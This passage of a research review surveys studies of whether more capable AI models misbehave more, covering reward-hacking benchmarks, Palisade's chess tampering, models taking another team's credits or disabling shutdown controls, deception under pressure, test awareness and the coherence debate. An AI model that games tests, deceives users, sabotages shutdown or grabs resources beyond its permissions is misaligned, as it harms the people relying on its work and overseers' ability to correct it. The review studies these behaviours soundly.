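Also in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used a language model to write large sets of questions and compared how models of different sizes answered them. Larger models were more likely to express a desire to acquire resources and to preserve their goals. More training on human feedback also led models to express a stronger desire to avoid shutdown.

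Omohundro and Bostrom expected almost any advanced agent to have these aims. But a language model learns from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that want to survive, and a larger model may just be better at imitating those stories. A model's answers to questions about resources also don't show whether it would try to acquire them.

Larger models are also better at recognising such statements. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested models with 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters as judges of other models' answers. On nine sets of statements about topics such as power, survival and shutdown, the smaller judges were much worse at preferring the harmless answer. Developers can therefore use a large model to train another not to express these wishes, but this training might not change what the model does when it has tools.

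### Reward hacking across companies' models

Recent tests look at actions, mostly in programming and office work. They differ in what they count as a hack.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that follows its instructions must fail these tests, so every pass is a hack. *EvilGenie* (2025) used 145 clearly stated programming problems and 9 ambiguous ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write whole programs, the largest of them an operating system kernel, and compared each program's results on tests the agent could see with its results on hidden tests.

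*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses multi-step data tasks that a model can complete honestly, but where shortcuts are also available. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) hides optional shortcuts in data that agents have to analyse.

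| Test | Models | Measure | How the rate relates to capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Eight, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba | Impossible tests passed | Generally rises, but newer Claude models hack less than an older one |
| *EvilGenie* | Three coding agents and several other models | Hacks on programming problems | Falls among Anthropic's reasoning models; higher for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems |
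| Zhao and colleagues | Three coding agents running various models | Gap between visible and hidden test results | Falls |
| Thaman | Thirteen, from four companies | Runs that use a shortcut | Varies widely among equally successful models |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Leading models, and four pairs before and after reasoning training | Unintended actions that score well | Rises with reasoning training |
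| Prasad and colleagues | Seven agents | Runs that exploit the planted shortcut | Varies from 20.8 to 76.1 per cent, in no simple order |

A model's success rate evidently doesn't determine how often it uses shortcuts. The widest difference in shortcut use between equally successful models is in Thaman's results, where Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and used no shortcuts, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9 per cent and used shortcuts in 11.8 per cent of its runs.

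A model's ranking also changes from test to test. Claude models had the lowest hacking rates in the comparisons by Thaman and by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1 per cent, in the test by Prasad and colleagues. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which covers 21 games with planted loopholes, reports that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. Models therefore have no single hacking rate to plot against capability, and the review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

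### The effect of training

The clearest pattern concerns reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through problems at length before it answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models, each made up of an original model and a version of it that had received this training. The trained version hacked more in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. On average, the rate quadrupled in the programming settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others. The training tasks included many mathematics and programming problems, so models may have learned to hack while solving them.

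Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. V3, which learned mainly from examples, used shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning. Their success rates were much closer, at 77.8 and 81.2 per cent. Such a small improvement in success probably doesn't explain a 23-fold increase in shortcuts, although the models' training differed in more than one way.

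Giving a trained model more time to think has a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more hacking at high reasoning effort than at low effort in all six models, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model hacked less with more reasoning in at least one setting. By contrast, *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models that reasoned for longer were more honest when telling the truth had a downside. Extra reasoning makes models better at many tasks, so the two experiments should have agreed if capability by itself produced misbehaviour.

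Developers can also train against hacking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to tailor code to particular tests, and according to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributed this partly to training that rewarded it. Developers have since closed loopholes in training tasks and written more detailed grading rules. Later Claude models hacked less than Sonnet 3.7 in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and *EvilGenie* also reports that hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

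A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's own evaluation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of the time on impossible programming tasks, compared with 45 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions said not to hack, the rates were 20 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The newer model also hacked less on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer.

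These results contradict the idea that models must become more prone to hacking with every gain in capability. They don't show how much of the fall is due to targeted training, because Anthropic changed many other things between models. A rate of 20 per cent after an explicit instruction is still high.

### Harder tasks for stronger models

A fixed test becomes easier as models improve, and a model can usually complete an easy task without cheating. Thaman made the tasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but kept the same shortcuts. All thirteen models used shortcuts more often on the harder versions. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.2 per cent and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent.

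This matters because people give stronger models harder work. GPT-4o used shortcuts in 0.9 per cent of runs on the standard tasks and 4.1 per cent on the hard ones. Suppose a firm replaces GPT-4o on standard tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 on hard tasks. The rate rises slightly, from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent, although Opus 4.5 has the lower rate at each level of difficulty. (The difference is too small to be statistically reliable, but the same arithmetic applies to larger ones.)

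Thaman joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and hacking also generally increased with length. This supports a link between risk and goal complexity, if complexity means the number of steps. But the increase was sharpest at the fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check for itself, so the difficulty of checking may matter more than the number of steps.

Zhao and colleagues measured length by the amount of code in a finished program. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the visible tests. But program length explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs, so some programs had larger or smaller gaps than their length would suggest.

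### Chess with access to the computer

Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, which plays far better than any of them, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, readily interfered with the game instead of relying on their own play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after prompting.

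A model told to win at chess can use its access to the computer to win instead of playing better moves, and if it can't beat Stockfish, this is the only way that works. It doesn't need a more complicated goal or better chess skills to do this, because the access lets it act on more than the chessboard.

Capability in a broader sense still mattered, since a model has to notice the second solution and carry it out. *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes o1-preview, which wrote in its notes while losing that the task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

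Critics reply that the instruction was ambiguous. Someone given a seemingly impossible task and unusual tools might reasonably conclude that the real puzzle is to find a way around the game. On this interpretation, the models misunderstood the researchers rather than defied them, so the experiment is weaker evidence of bad intentions. The interpretation is less reassuring about safety, because people's instructions to AI systems usually leave some conditions unstated.

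Other experiments change the environment but keep the same models and tasks. Thaman protected the files used for grading, limited access to other files and added checks on intermediate steps. The average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss of successful work. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from models, successful hacks fell nearly to zero, but the models also did worse at legitimate tasks.

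The wording of the instructions can also have a large effect. On one set of impossible problems, the rate at which GPT-5 exploited the tests fell from 92 per cent with the loosest instructions to 1 per cent with the strictest, which told it to stop and report a flawed test. It is therefore risky to compare models tested with different instructions.

### Instrumental shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested more directly for the behaviour that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent short of computing credits can take some from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it can disable the controls that are about to shut down its work.

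The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two-thirds of these, with rates of 17.3 and 16.7 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the most capable models in the test, took none in 168 runs each. Their true rates may still be above zero, because a model that took a shortcut 1 per cent of the time would have about an 18 per cent chance of taking none in 168 independent runs.

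The researchers ran every task in eight versions to find out what caused the behaviour.

| Change to the task | Effect on shortcuts |
| --- | --- |
| The official procedure no longer works | Up from 4 to 37 of 210 runs |
| The rules are vague | Up 4.8 percentage points |
| The instructions stress that success is critical | No change |
| The shortcut is allowed but no longer useful | Down 7.6 points from when it is allowed and useful |

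So the models took shortcuts mostly when doing so helped them finish the task. When the official route to more credits failed, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

This is evidence that models sometimes break rules because doing so is useful, as instrumental convergence would suggest, but not that they have a lasting desire for resources, since each model sought credits for a task someone had assigned to it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users' interests. They also urge caution about earlier shutdown tests, in which some models often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. A later analysis attributed much of that behaviour to unclear instructions about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

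### Deception

Studies of deception disagree about the direction of the trend. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressured models to contradict their own beliefs, which it measured separately. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. The rank correlation between computing power and honesty was about −0.6, where −1 would mean that honesty fell with every increase in computing power.

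*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looked for deception when nothing in the prompt encouraged it, and found that it generally declined in larger and newer models. There were exceptions. For example, one of the paper's measures of deception rose from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. The two results are compatible if larger models are more honest without pressure to deceive but respond more strongly to that pressure.

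*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a neutral version and a version that added pressure, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between aims. In a typical deception, the model reports a successful download after a tool's output has shown that the file doesn't exist. The additions increased deception in every model and all three types of task.

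With these additions, more capable models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks and slightly more in programming tasks. In long tasks the average deception rate was 87 per cent, which left little room for most models to differ. A model's developer often predicted how much it deceived better than its capability did. Claude Sonnet 5 and the more capable Opus 5 behaved very similarly. In the long tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived in 48 per cent of cases and GLM 5.3-Flash in 94 per cent, although their capability scores were similar.

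### Inability and awareness of tests

A low rate of misbehaviour can simply mean that a model isn't capable of misbehaving. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 hacked in only 20.8 per cent of Prasad and colleagues' runs, by far the lowest rate. But in 99 of its 178 runs, it recorded no experiments at all. The observed rate is a product:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{share of runs with real work} \times \text{hacking rate in those runs}$$

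For Kimi K2.5, this is 79/178 × 46.8 per cent, or 20.8 per cent. A version with the same tendency to hack that worked on the task every time would have more than double the observed rate. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw a similar problem in their harder settings, where some models that hadn't yet had reasoning training couldn't get far enough to hack anything. They therefore kept most of their hacks easy, but tests with easy hacks may miss more sophisticated behaviour in the strongest models.

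Weak models can also appear to hack more than they do because they program poorly. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. A weak model might try to build a database without cheating, get each feature to work separately, and fail when the hidden tests combine them. Part of the reported decline in hacking among stronger models may therefore reflect better programming.

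Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. They seldom say that they have recognised one. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in 1,680 transcripts, but recognising a test could affect a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't mention it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more.

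A result from Xu and colleagues points in the same direction. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7 per cent of tasks when they offered one inducement, but in only 19.3 per cent when they combined four, while its refusals rose from 24.2 to 57 per cent. The combined inducements were probably easier to recognise as manipulation. This explanation is tentative because the experiment tested only one model and added the inducements in a fixed order.

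If stronger models are better at recognising tests, their measured rates of hacking could fall even if their behaviour outside tests stayed the same. Successful training against hacking would also lower the measured rates. Models from different companies differ in size, training and awareness of tests, and none of the cross-company comparisons varies only one of these. Pan and colleagues did isolate size, but they used small networks that could not recognise when they were being tested.

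## Experiments on whether more capable models pursue goals more coherently

A model's rate of reward hacking measures how often it misbehaves, but not whether its separate acts of misbehaviour serve the same end. The verbal argument for existential risk holds only if they do. To take control from humanity against resistance, a system would have to pursue a wrong goal through many actions that built on each other. A system whose errors went in a different direction each time could cause terrible accidents, but would be unlikely to keep any power it gained by mistake.

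Suppose each of a system's actions pushes the world one step towards or away from some unintended outcome. If 10,000 actions all push the same way, the world moves 10,000 steps. If each action is equally likely to push either way, the world typically ends up only about 100 steps from where it started. But if 55 per cent of the actions push towards the outcome and 45 per cent push away, the world moves about 1,000 steps towards it, even though this slight tendency is hard to detect from any single action.

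MIRI expects capable systems to be coherent, because it regards solving long problems as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Others expect them to be inconsistent, as people are. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out which view is closer to the truth, but they have measured several different things and called them all coherence.

### A survey of animals, people, organisations and models

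In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested it with the help of 14 volunteers with a scientific background. Four of them each listed entities of one kind (machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people or organisations), 60 in all. Five volunteers, including one of the list-writers, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the volunteers knew the hypothesis.

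*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions given to the volunteers who judged coherence. They had to consider how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Within each category, these volunteers generally gave lower coherence rankings to the entities that another group had ranked as more intelligent.

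The volunteers mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. If coherence means that one goal explains everything a system does, a thermostat scores well, but only because it does so little. A person with a job, two children and an interest in chess is harder to describe with one goal, but doesn't necessarily pursue each of their goals less effectively. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that people might mistake a clever plan for incoherence if they didn't understand it.

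The lists could also have created part of the pattern. Suppose a company becomes well known only if it is very clever or very single-minded. The less clever companies on a list of well-known companies will then all be single-minded, even if the two traits are unrelated among companies in general. The survey is therefore weak evidence about AI, and Sohl-Dickstein presented it as a pilot.

### Measuring scattered error

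Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these judgements with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and checked whether its errors agreed with each other. Statisticians divide error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their own average. A model that picks the same wrong option all 30 times has only bias. Error-incoherence is the part of the total that comes from variance, added up over all the questions $i$ in a set:

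$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when the errors cancel out on average. An invented comparison shows how a better model can have a higher score:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 80% |

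The newer model has less bias and less variance than the older one. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen further.

Error-incoherence behaves even more oddly on a single pass-or-fail test, where it equals the program's pass rate. If a program passes the test in a share $s$ of its attempts, its error is $1-s$, its squared bias is $(1-s)^2$ and its variance is $s(1-s)$. Dividing the variance by the error leaves $s$, so a program that passes 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent. Over many tests, error-incoherence tracks the pass rate less closely, since a test that the program always fails adds only bias and one that it always passes adds no error, but a rise in error-incoherence can still be a sign of improvement.

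Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They gave the models graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and some of the questions about survival and shutdown from Perez and colleagues' work at Anthropic. They also had models repair real software and checked the repairs with automatic tests (SWE-bench). They collected at least 30 attempts at almost every task. For each GPQA and MMLU question, they collected three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

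### Longer reasoning and more actions

In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length for every task and every leading model. In the software repairs, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at any given length, although the larger ones made fewer errors.

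Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers divided each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more scattered.

By contrast, allowing the models more reasoning made them more accurate and slightly lowered error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning alone therefore doesn't seem to make a model's answers vary more. An attempt that runs much longer than usual may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

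These results bear on goal complexity if that means how many steps a goal requires. According to the verbal argument, longer plans give an agent more reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Hägele and colleagues found that longer tasks also make a model's failures look less like the steady pursuit of any goal. Both effects could occur together, because an agent can have a reason to do something without doing it reliably.

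### Larger models

Model size had a mixed effect. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their remaining errors on the easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence did not rise for Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest general-knowledge questions. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

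The researchers also trained their own small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that improves something step by step. The optimiser's task was like walking to the lowest point of a long, narrow valley, but in four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 of its walks and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each next step. Then they had each network choose its own steps from 4,096 starting points.

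Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point. As network size increased, bias, the distance from the lowest point to the average finishing point, fell much faster than the scatter of finishing points around that average. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is encouraging, but every walk in the training data led to the right place, so there was little chance of the networks learning a wrong goal. Developers of real systems worry about training data that fit both the intended goal and an unintended one. An agent trained on such data can consistently pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

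### Averaging several answers

Scattered errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same.

In the invented comparison, the newer model has a variance of 0.08 and a squared bias of 0.02. Averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.02 and the model's error-incoherence from 80 to 50 per cent. Averaging sixteen would cut the variance to 0.005 and error-incoherence to 20 per cent. The total error would then be 0.025, down from 0.10, and most of it would be consistent.

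Averaging repeated attempts works for questions, but often not for actions. An agent that has deleted a customer's database can't try another fifteen times and take the average. But an agent could compare several plans before acting, and companies have good commercial reasons to build agents that do so. If they succeed, the remaining errors will be the ones that all the plans share.

### What the share leaves out

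Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. On their blog, they give the example of an AI system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

An online critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", which is not what the researchers measured. By their measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A superintelligence could also have very high error-incoherence because it made almost no errors, which would be no reason to expect it to be harmless.

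One of the researchers accepted part of this criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract has "incoherence". The researchers also narrowed the claim in their blog post from "scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to the claim that larger models' errors will not necessarily be more coherent. But they still predict in the revised paper that future systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

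The paper defends its measure by arguing that the make-up of errors matters whatever their total, because copies of a model will not work together if the model pursues a different unintended goal in each run. This is a fair point about copies, but even when variance accounts for most of the error in single actions, there can still be a strong tendency over many. In the example of the 10,000 actions, suppose the designers wanted the world to stay where it was. Variance then accounts for 99 per cent of the error in each action, but only about 1 per cent of the error over all 10,000, because the random pushes mostly cancel out while the slight tendency adds up. The experiments found the opposite trend, so the models evidently had no steady tendency of this kind that dominated their errors in those tasks.

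The measure also doesn't reliably separate goals from abilities. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong has a large bias, but probably just has a false belief about chemistry. Conversely, a system that hid a wrong goal and answered every test question correctly would have no error to divide. The researchers reply that such a system would show bias because it would consistently cause an unintended outcome. That is true only if the test includes a situation in which the system acts on its hidden goal.

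Varied behaviour can serve a single goal. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player wins some rounds and loses others. An experimenter who counted each loss as an error would find the player incoherent.

### Disputes about the causes

Another objection in the critique is that the paper emphasizes its results selectively, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most comparisons between language models. In Gemma 3's general-knowledge results, for instance, it fell in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers replied that more capable systems were more incoherent in two of the three kinds of evidence. But those two are the survey and the small networks, which least resemble current AI systems. The blog post's description of the relationship as "inconsistent" is a better summary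 than the abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", although both are accurate.

Another critic questioned the comparison between shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Short reasoning may make only one or two answers seem plausible, while longer reasoning can produce an argument for any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering it. The link between length and errors that vary between attempts is still useful for predicting how a model will fail, but the experiments don't establish that one causes the other.

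Another criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look for easily available information, or weigh two conflicting principles badly. The critic who raised this suggested repeating the instruction just before the agent's decision. If that prevented most of the failures, the main problem would be memory, and a technical fix might make models much more coherent within a single model generation.

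Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect scattered behaviour. A language model can behave in an enormous number of ways, and hardly any of them amount to pursuing one fixed goal. According to the critique, hardly any of them amount to writing grammatical English either, but training achieves that. Hägele and colleagues agree that developers can train for a property if they work at it, but point out that companies work to reduce total error, not to change how that error divides between bias and variance.

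### When the training goal is wrong

Bias can arise because a model falls short of its training objective or because that objective differs from what its designers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had almost none of the second kind, since the designers want correct answers to science questions. As capability rises, they expect variance and the first kind of bias to shrink towards zero. If the objective is flawed, the bias from that flaw would remain and come to account for most of the error.

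A clumsy delivery robot sometimes drops a parcel in a pond and sometimes takes it to the wrong street. Better training removes those errors, but if the robot's objective is still to maximize the number of parcels registered as delivered, it will throw parcels over fences more consistently. Its total error may fall while the part that comes from pursuing the wrong goal grows.

The researchers therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and badly chosen objectives. Their results are evidence against one way a system could come to pursue a wrong goal coherently, which is by developing a goal that nobody trained it to have. The results are much less relevant to the way described by the mathematical models of flawed proxies.

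### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated preferences are coherent. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would not be mistaken for a preference.

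A model with coherent preferences shouldn't prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle like this. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to fit all of a model's choices with one scale of value, or utility. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and some random variation $v_x$, and the chance that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is $\Phi(d)$, where

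$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The function $\Phi$ turns this scaled difference in utility into a probability. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model prefers the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. Utility scales built this way were better at predicting the choices of larger models, when tested on choices the researchers had not used to build the scales.

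Larger models were consistent in other ways too. The value they gave to a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. They also tended to value a situation by its likely outcomes, a simple form of valuing means for their ends. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

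Consistent preferences can be good or bad. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which their own preferences would change, as instrumental convergence would predict. But they were also more strongly opposed to gaining power through coercion, and their preference for other kinds of power didn't change with size.

These results all concern answers to questions, so, as with Perez and colleagues' results, a larger model may simply be better at imitation, in this case of one consistent imaginary person. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models do more than repeat biases from their training data, partly because the researchers could also read the utilities from the models' internal activity. This makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of wording, but it doesn't show that a model with tools would work for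 months to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

### Direct tests of goal-directedness

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score with its own abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

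In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure each block any number of times with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's measuring skill would allow it to reach 17. If it reaches only 16, its goal-directedness is 50 per cent. A model that measures badly can still score 100 per cent if it makes full use of the skill it has.

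Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025. They first measured each model's ability on separate parts of a task, such as estimating a block's height, and then gave it the whole task. Most models failed to use their abilities fully on the whole task, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Instructions meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

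A model's goal-directedness was fairly similar from one task to another, and it differed from the model's success rate. This makes it a promising measure of propensity, but eight models from three companies are too few to establish how it changes with capability. The researchers also excluded reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions.

They think people may not want fully goal-directed systems, because a system that uses every available means to make money will commit fraud if fraud pays. They also see excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI system to use unsafe means towards a long-term goal.

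*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in simple mazes. As the mazes got larger and had more walls, the model chose the best move less often and its choices varied more. This agrees with the finding that harder tasks produce more scattered errors. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

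The model also made a consistent kind of error. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

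The model may have been drawn to the key because keys are usually worth having in games and in the stories it was trained on. This is a small example of an agent being drawn to something that is often useful as a means, even when it serves no purpose. It is hardly evidence of a desire for power, but it shows that errors in a task with one clear goal can be systematic.

Arghal and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the maze, including the model's estimates of its own position and the goal's. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some moves that looked aimless may therefore have been sensible attempts to reach the goal, based on a slightly wrong estimate of its location. Better perception would make such a model look more coherent without changing its goal.

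### Whether the results conflict

The findings seem to contradict each other only if coherence is a single property.

| Study | What it measured | How it changed with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sohl-Dickstein's survey | How consistent people think an entity's behaviour is | Fell |
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that varies between attempts | Fell on easy questions; level or rising on the hardest |
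| Mazeika and colleagues | Consistency of stated preferences | Rose |
| Everitt and colleagues | Use of existing abilities for a given goal | Unclear from eight models |
| Arghal and colleagues | Quality and variety of moves in a maze | Not tested, because there was only one model |

A larger language model can rank outcomes more consistently than a smaller one, while its remaining errors on hard tasks become more varied. Similarly, someone can say they prefer being fit every time a doctor asks, and still skip the gym for a different reason each week.

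Findings on questions about the model itself are in some tension. Hägele and colleagues show an example in which Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had firmer preferences. But the example had one of the highest variances in the set, and a model can have firm preferences about most outcomes while wavering on a few. If those few include its own shutdown, they matter more than their number suggests, but they would barely affect an average over 500 outcomes.

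None of these studies followed a model as it pursued an unintended goal over a long period, which is the kind of coherence that the argument for existential risk requires. Error-incoherence also does not account for successful attempts. A model that completes a week's work has kept to one goal all week, even if its occasional failures show no consistent pattern. Companies are training models to complete longer tasks, with considerable success, so more capable models probably pursue assigned goals more coherently. This coherence would become dangerous if the assigned goal were flawed, or if a model pursued a goal that nobody had assigned with the same persistence.

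### Incoherent humans and their power

Critics of the hot mess theory conclude that a much more powerful agent can be dangerous even if it is incoherent. People break their resolutions, vote for contradictory policies and change their minds, yet they dominate every other species. A person who pours bleach down a drain kills the amoebas in it, even if the amoebas behave more consistently than the person does.

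Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, effective capability still rises fivefold. By this estimate, lower coherence makes a more capable system less dangerous only if coherence falls faster than capability grows. None of the experiments measured both on a scale that allows this comparison.

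However, amoebas don't resist people, who harm most other species as a side effect and without a sustained plan. A system that tried to disempower humanity would face opponents who noticed and responded. People who carry out long projects against opposition seldom rely on their own consistency. They use written plans, contracts and chains of command, and they replace colleagues who lose interest. An army, for example, can keep fighting for years even when many of its soldiers would rather be at home.

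The human case therefore shows that unreliable individuals can work effectively together if something keeps them working toward the same goal. AI systems could use similar methods, such as written records, checks on each other's work and the averaging that removed most of o4-mini's scattered error. These methods work equally well for good and bad goals, so a company that adds them to help its agents finish their work would also make the agents better at pursuing any mistaken goal they shared.

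Many agents can also have a large combined effect without anyone coordinating them. Farmers' aims differ and change, but nearly all farmers want more income, so they keep clearing forest year after year even though no one plans to destroy it. Copies of one AI model are more alike than any group of farmers. If they shared a slight preference for keeping resources they no longer needed, it might be undetectable in any single run but still have a large effect over millions of runs.

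## What deployed systems show

Experimenters can hold a model's task and instructions fixed, but their tests omit much of what matters in practice, such as the permissions customers grant and the monitoring developers do. There is now some evidence from outside the laboratory. Evaluators have measured how quickly capability is rising, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic described cases in which their models acted on real computers and websites in ways nobody intended. Most of Anthropic's published cases come from its own tests and internal use, so they are evidence about models that can act on real systems, but not about typical customer use.

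### The length of tasks that models can complete

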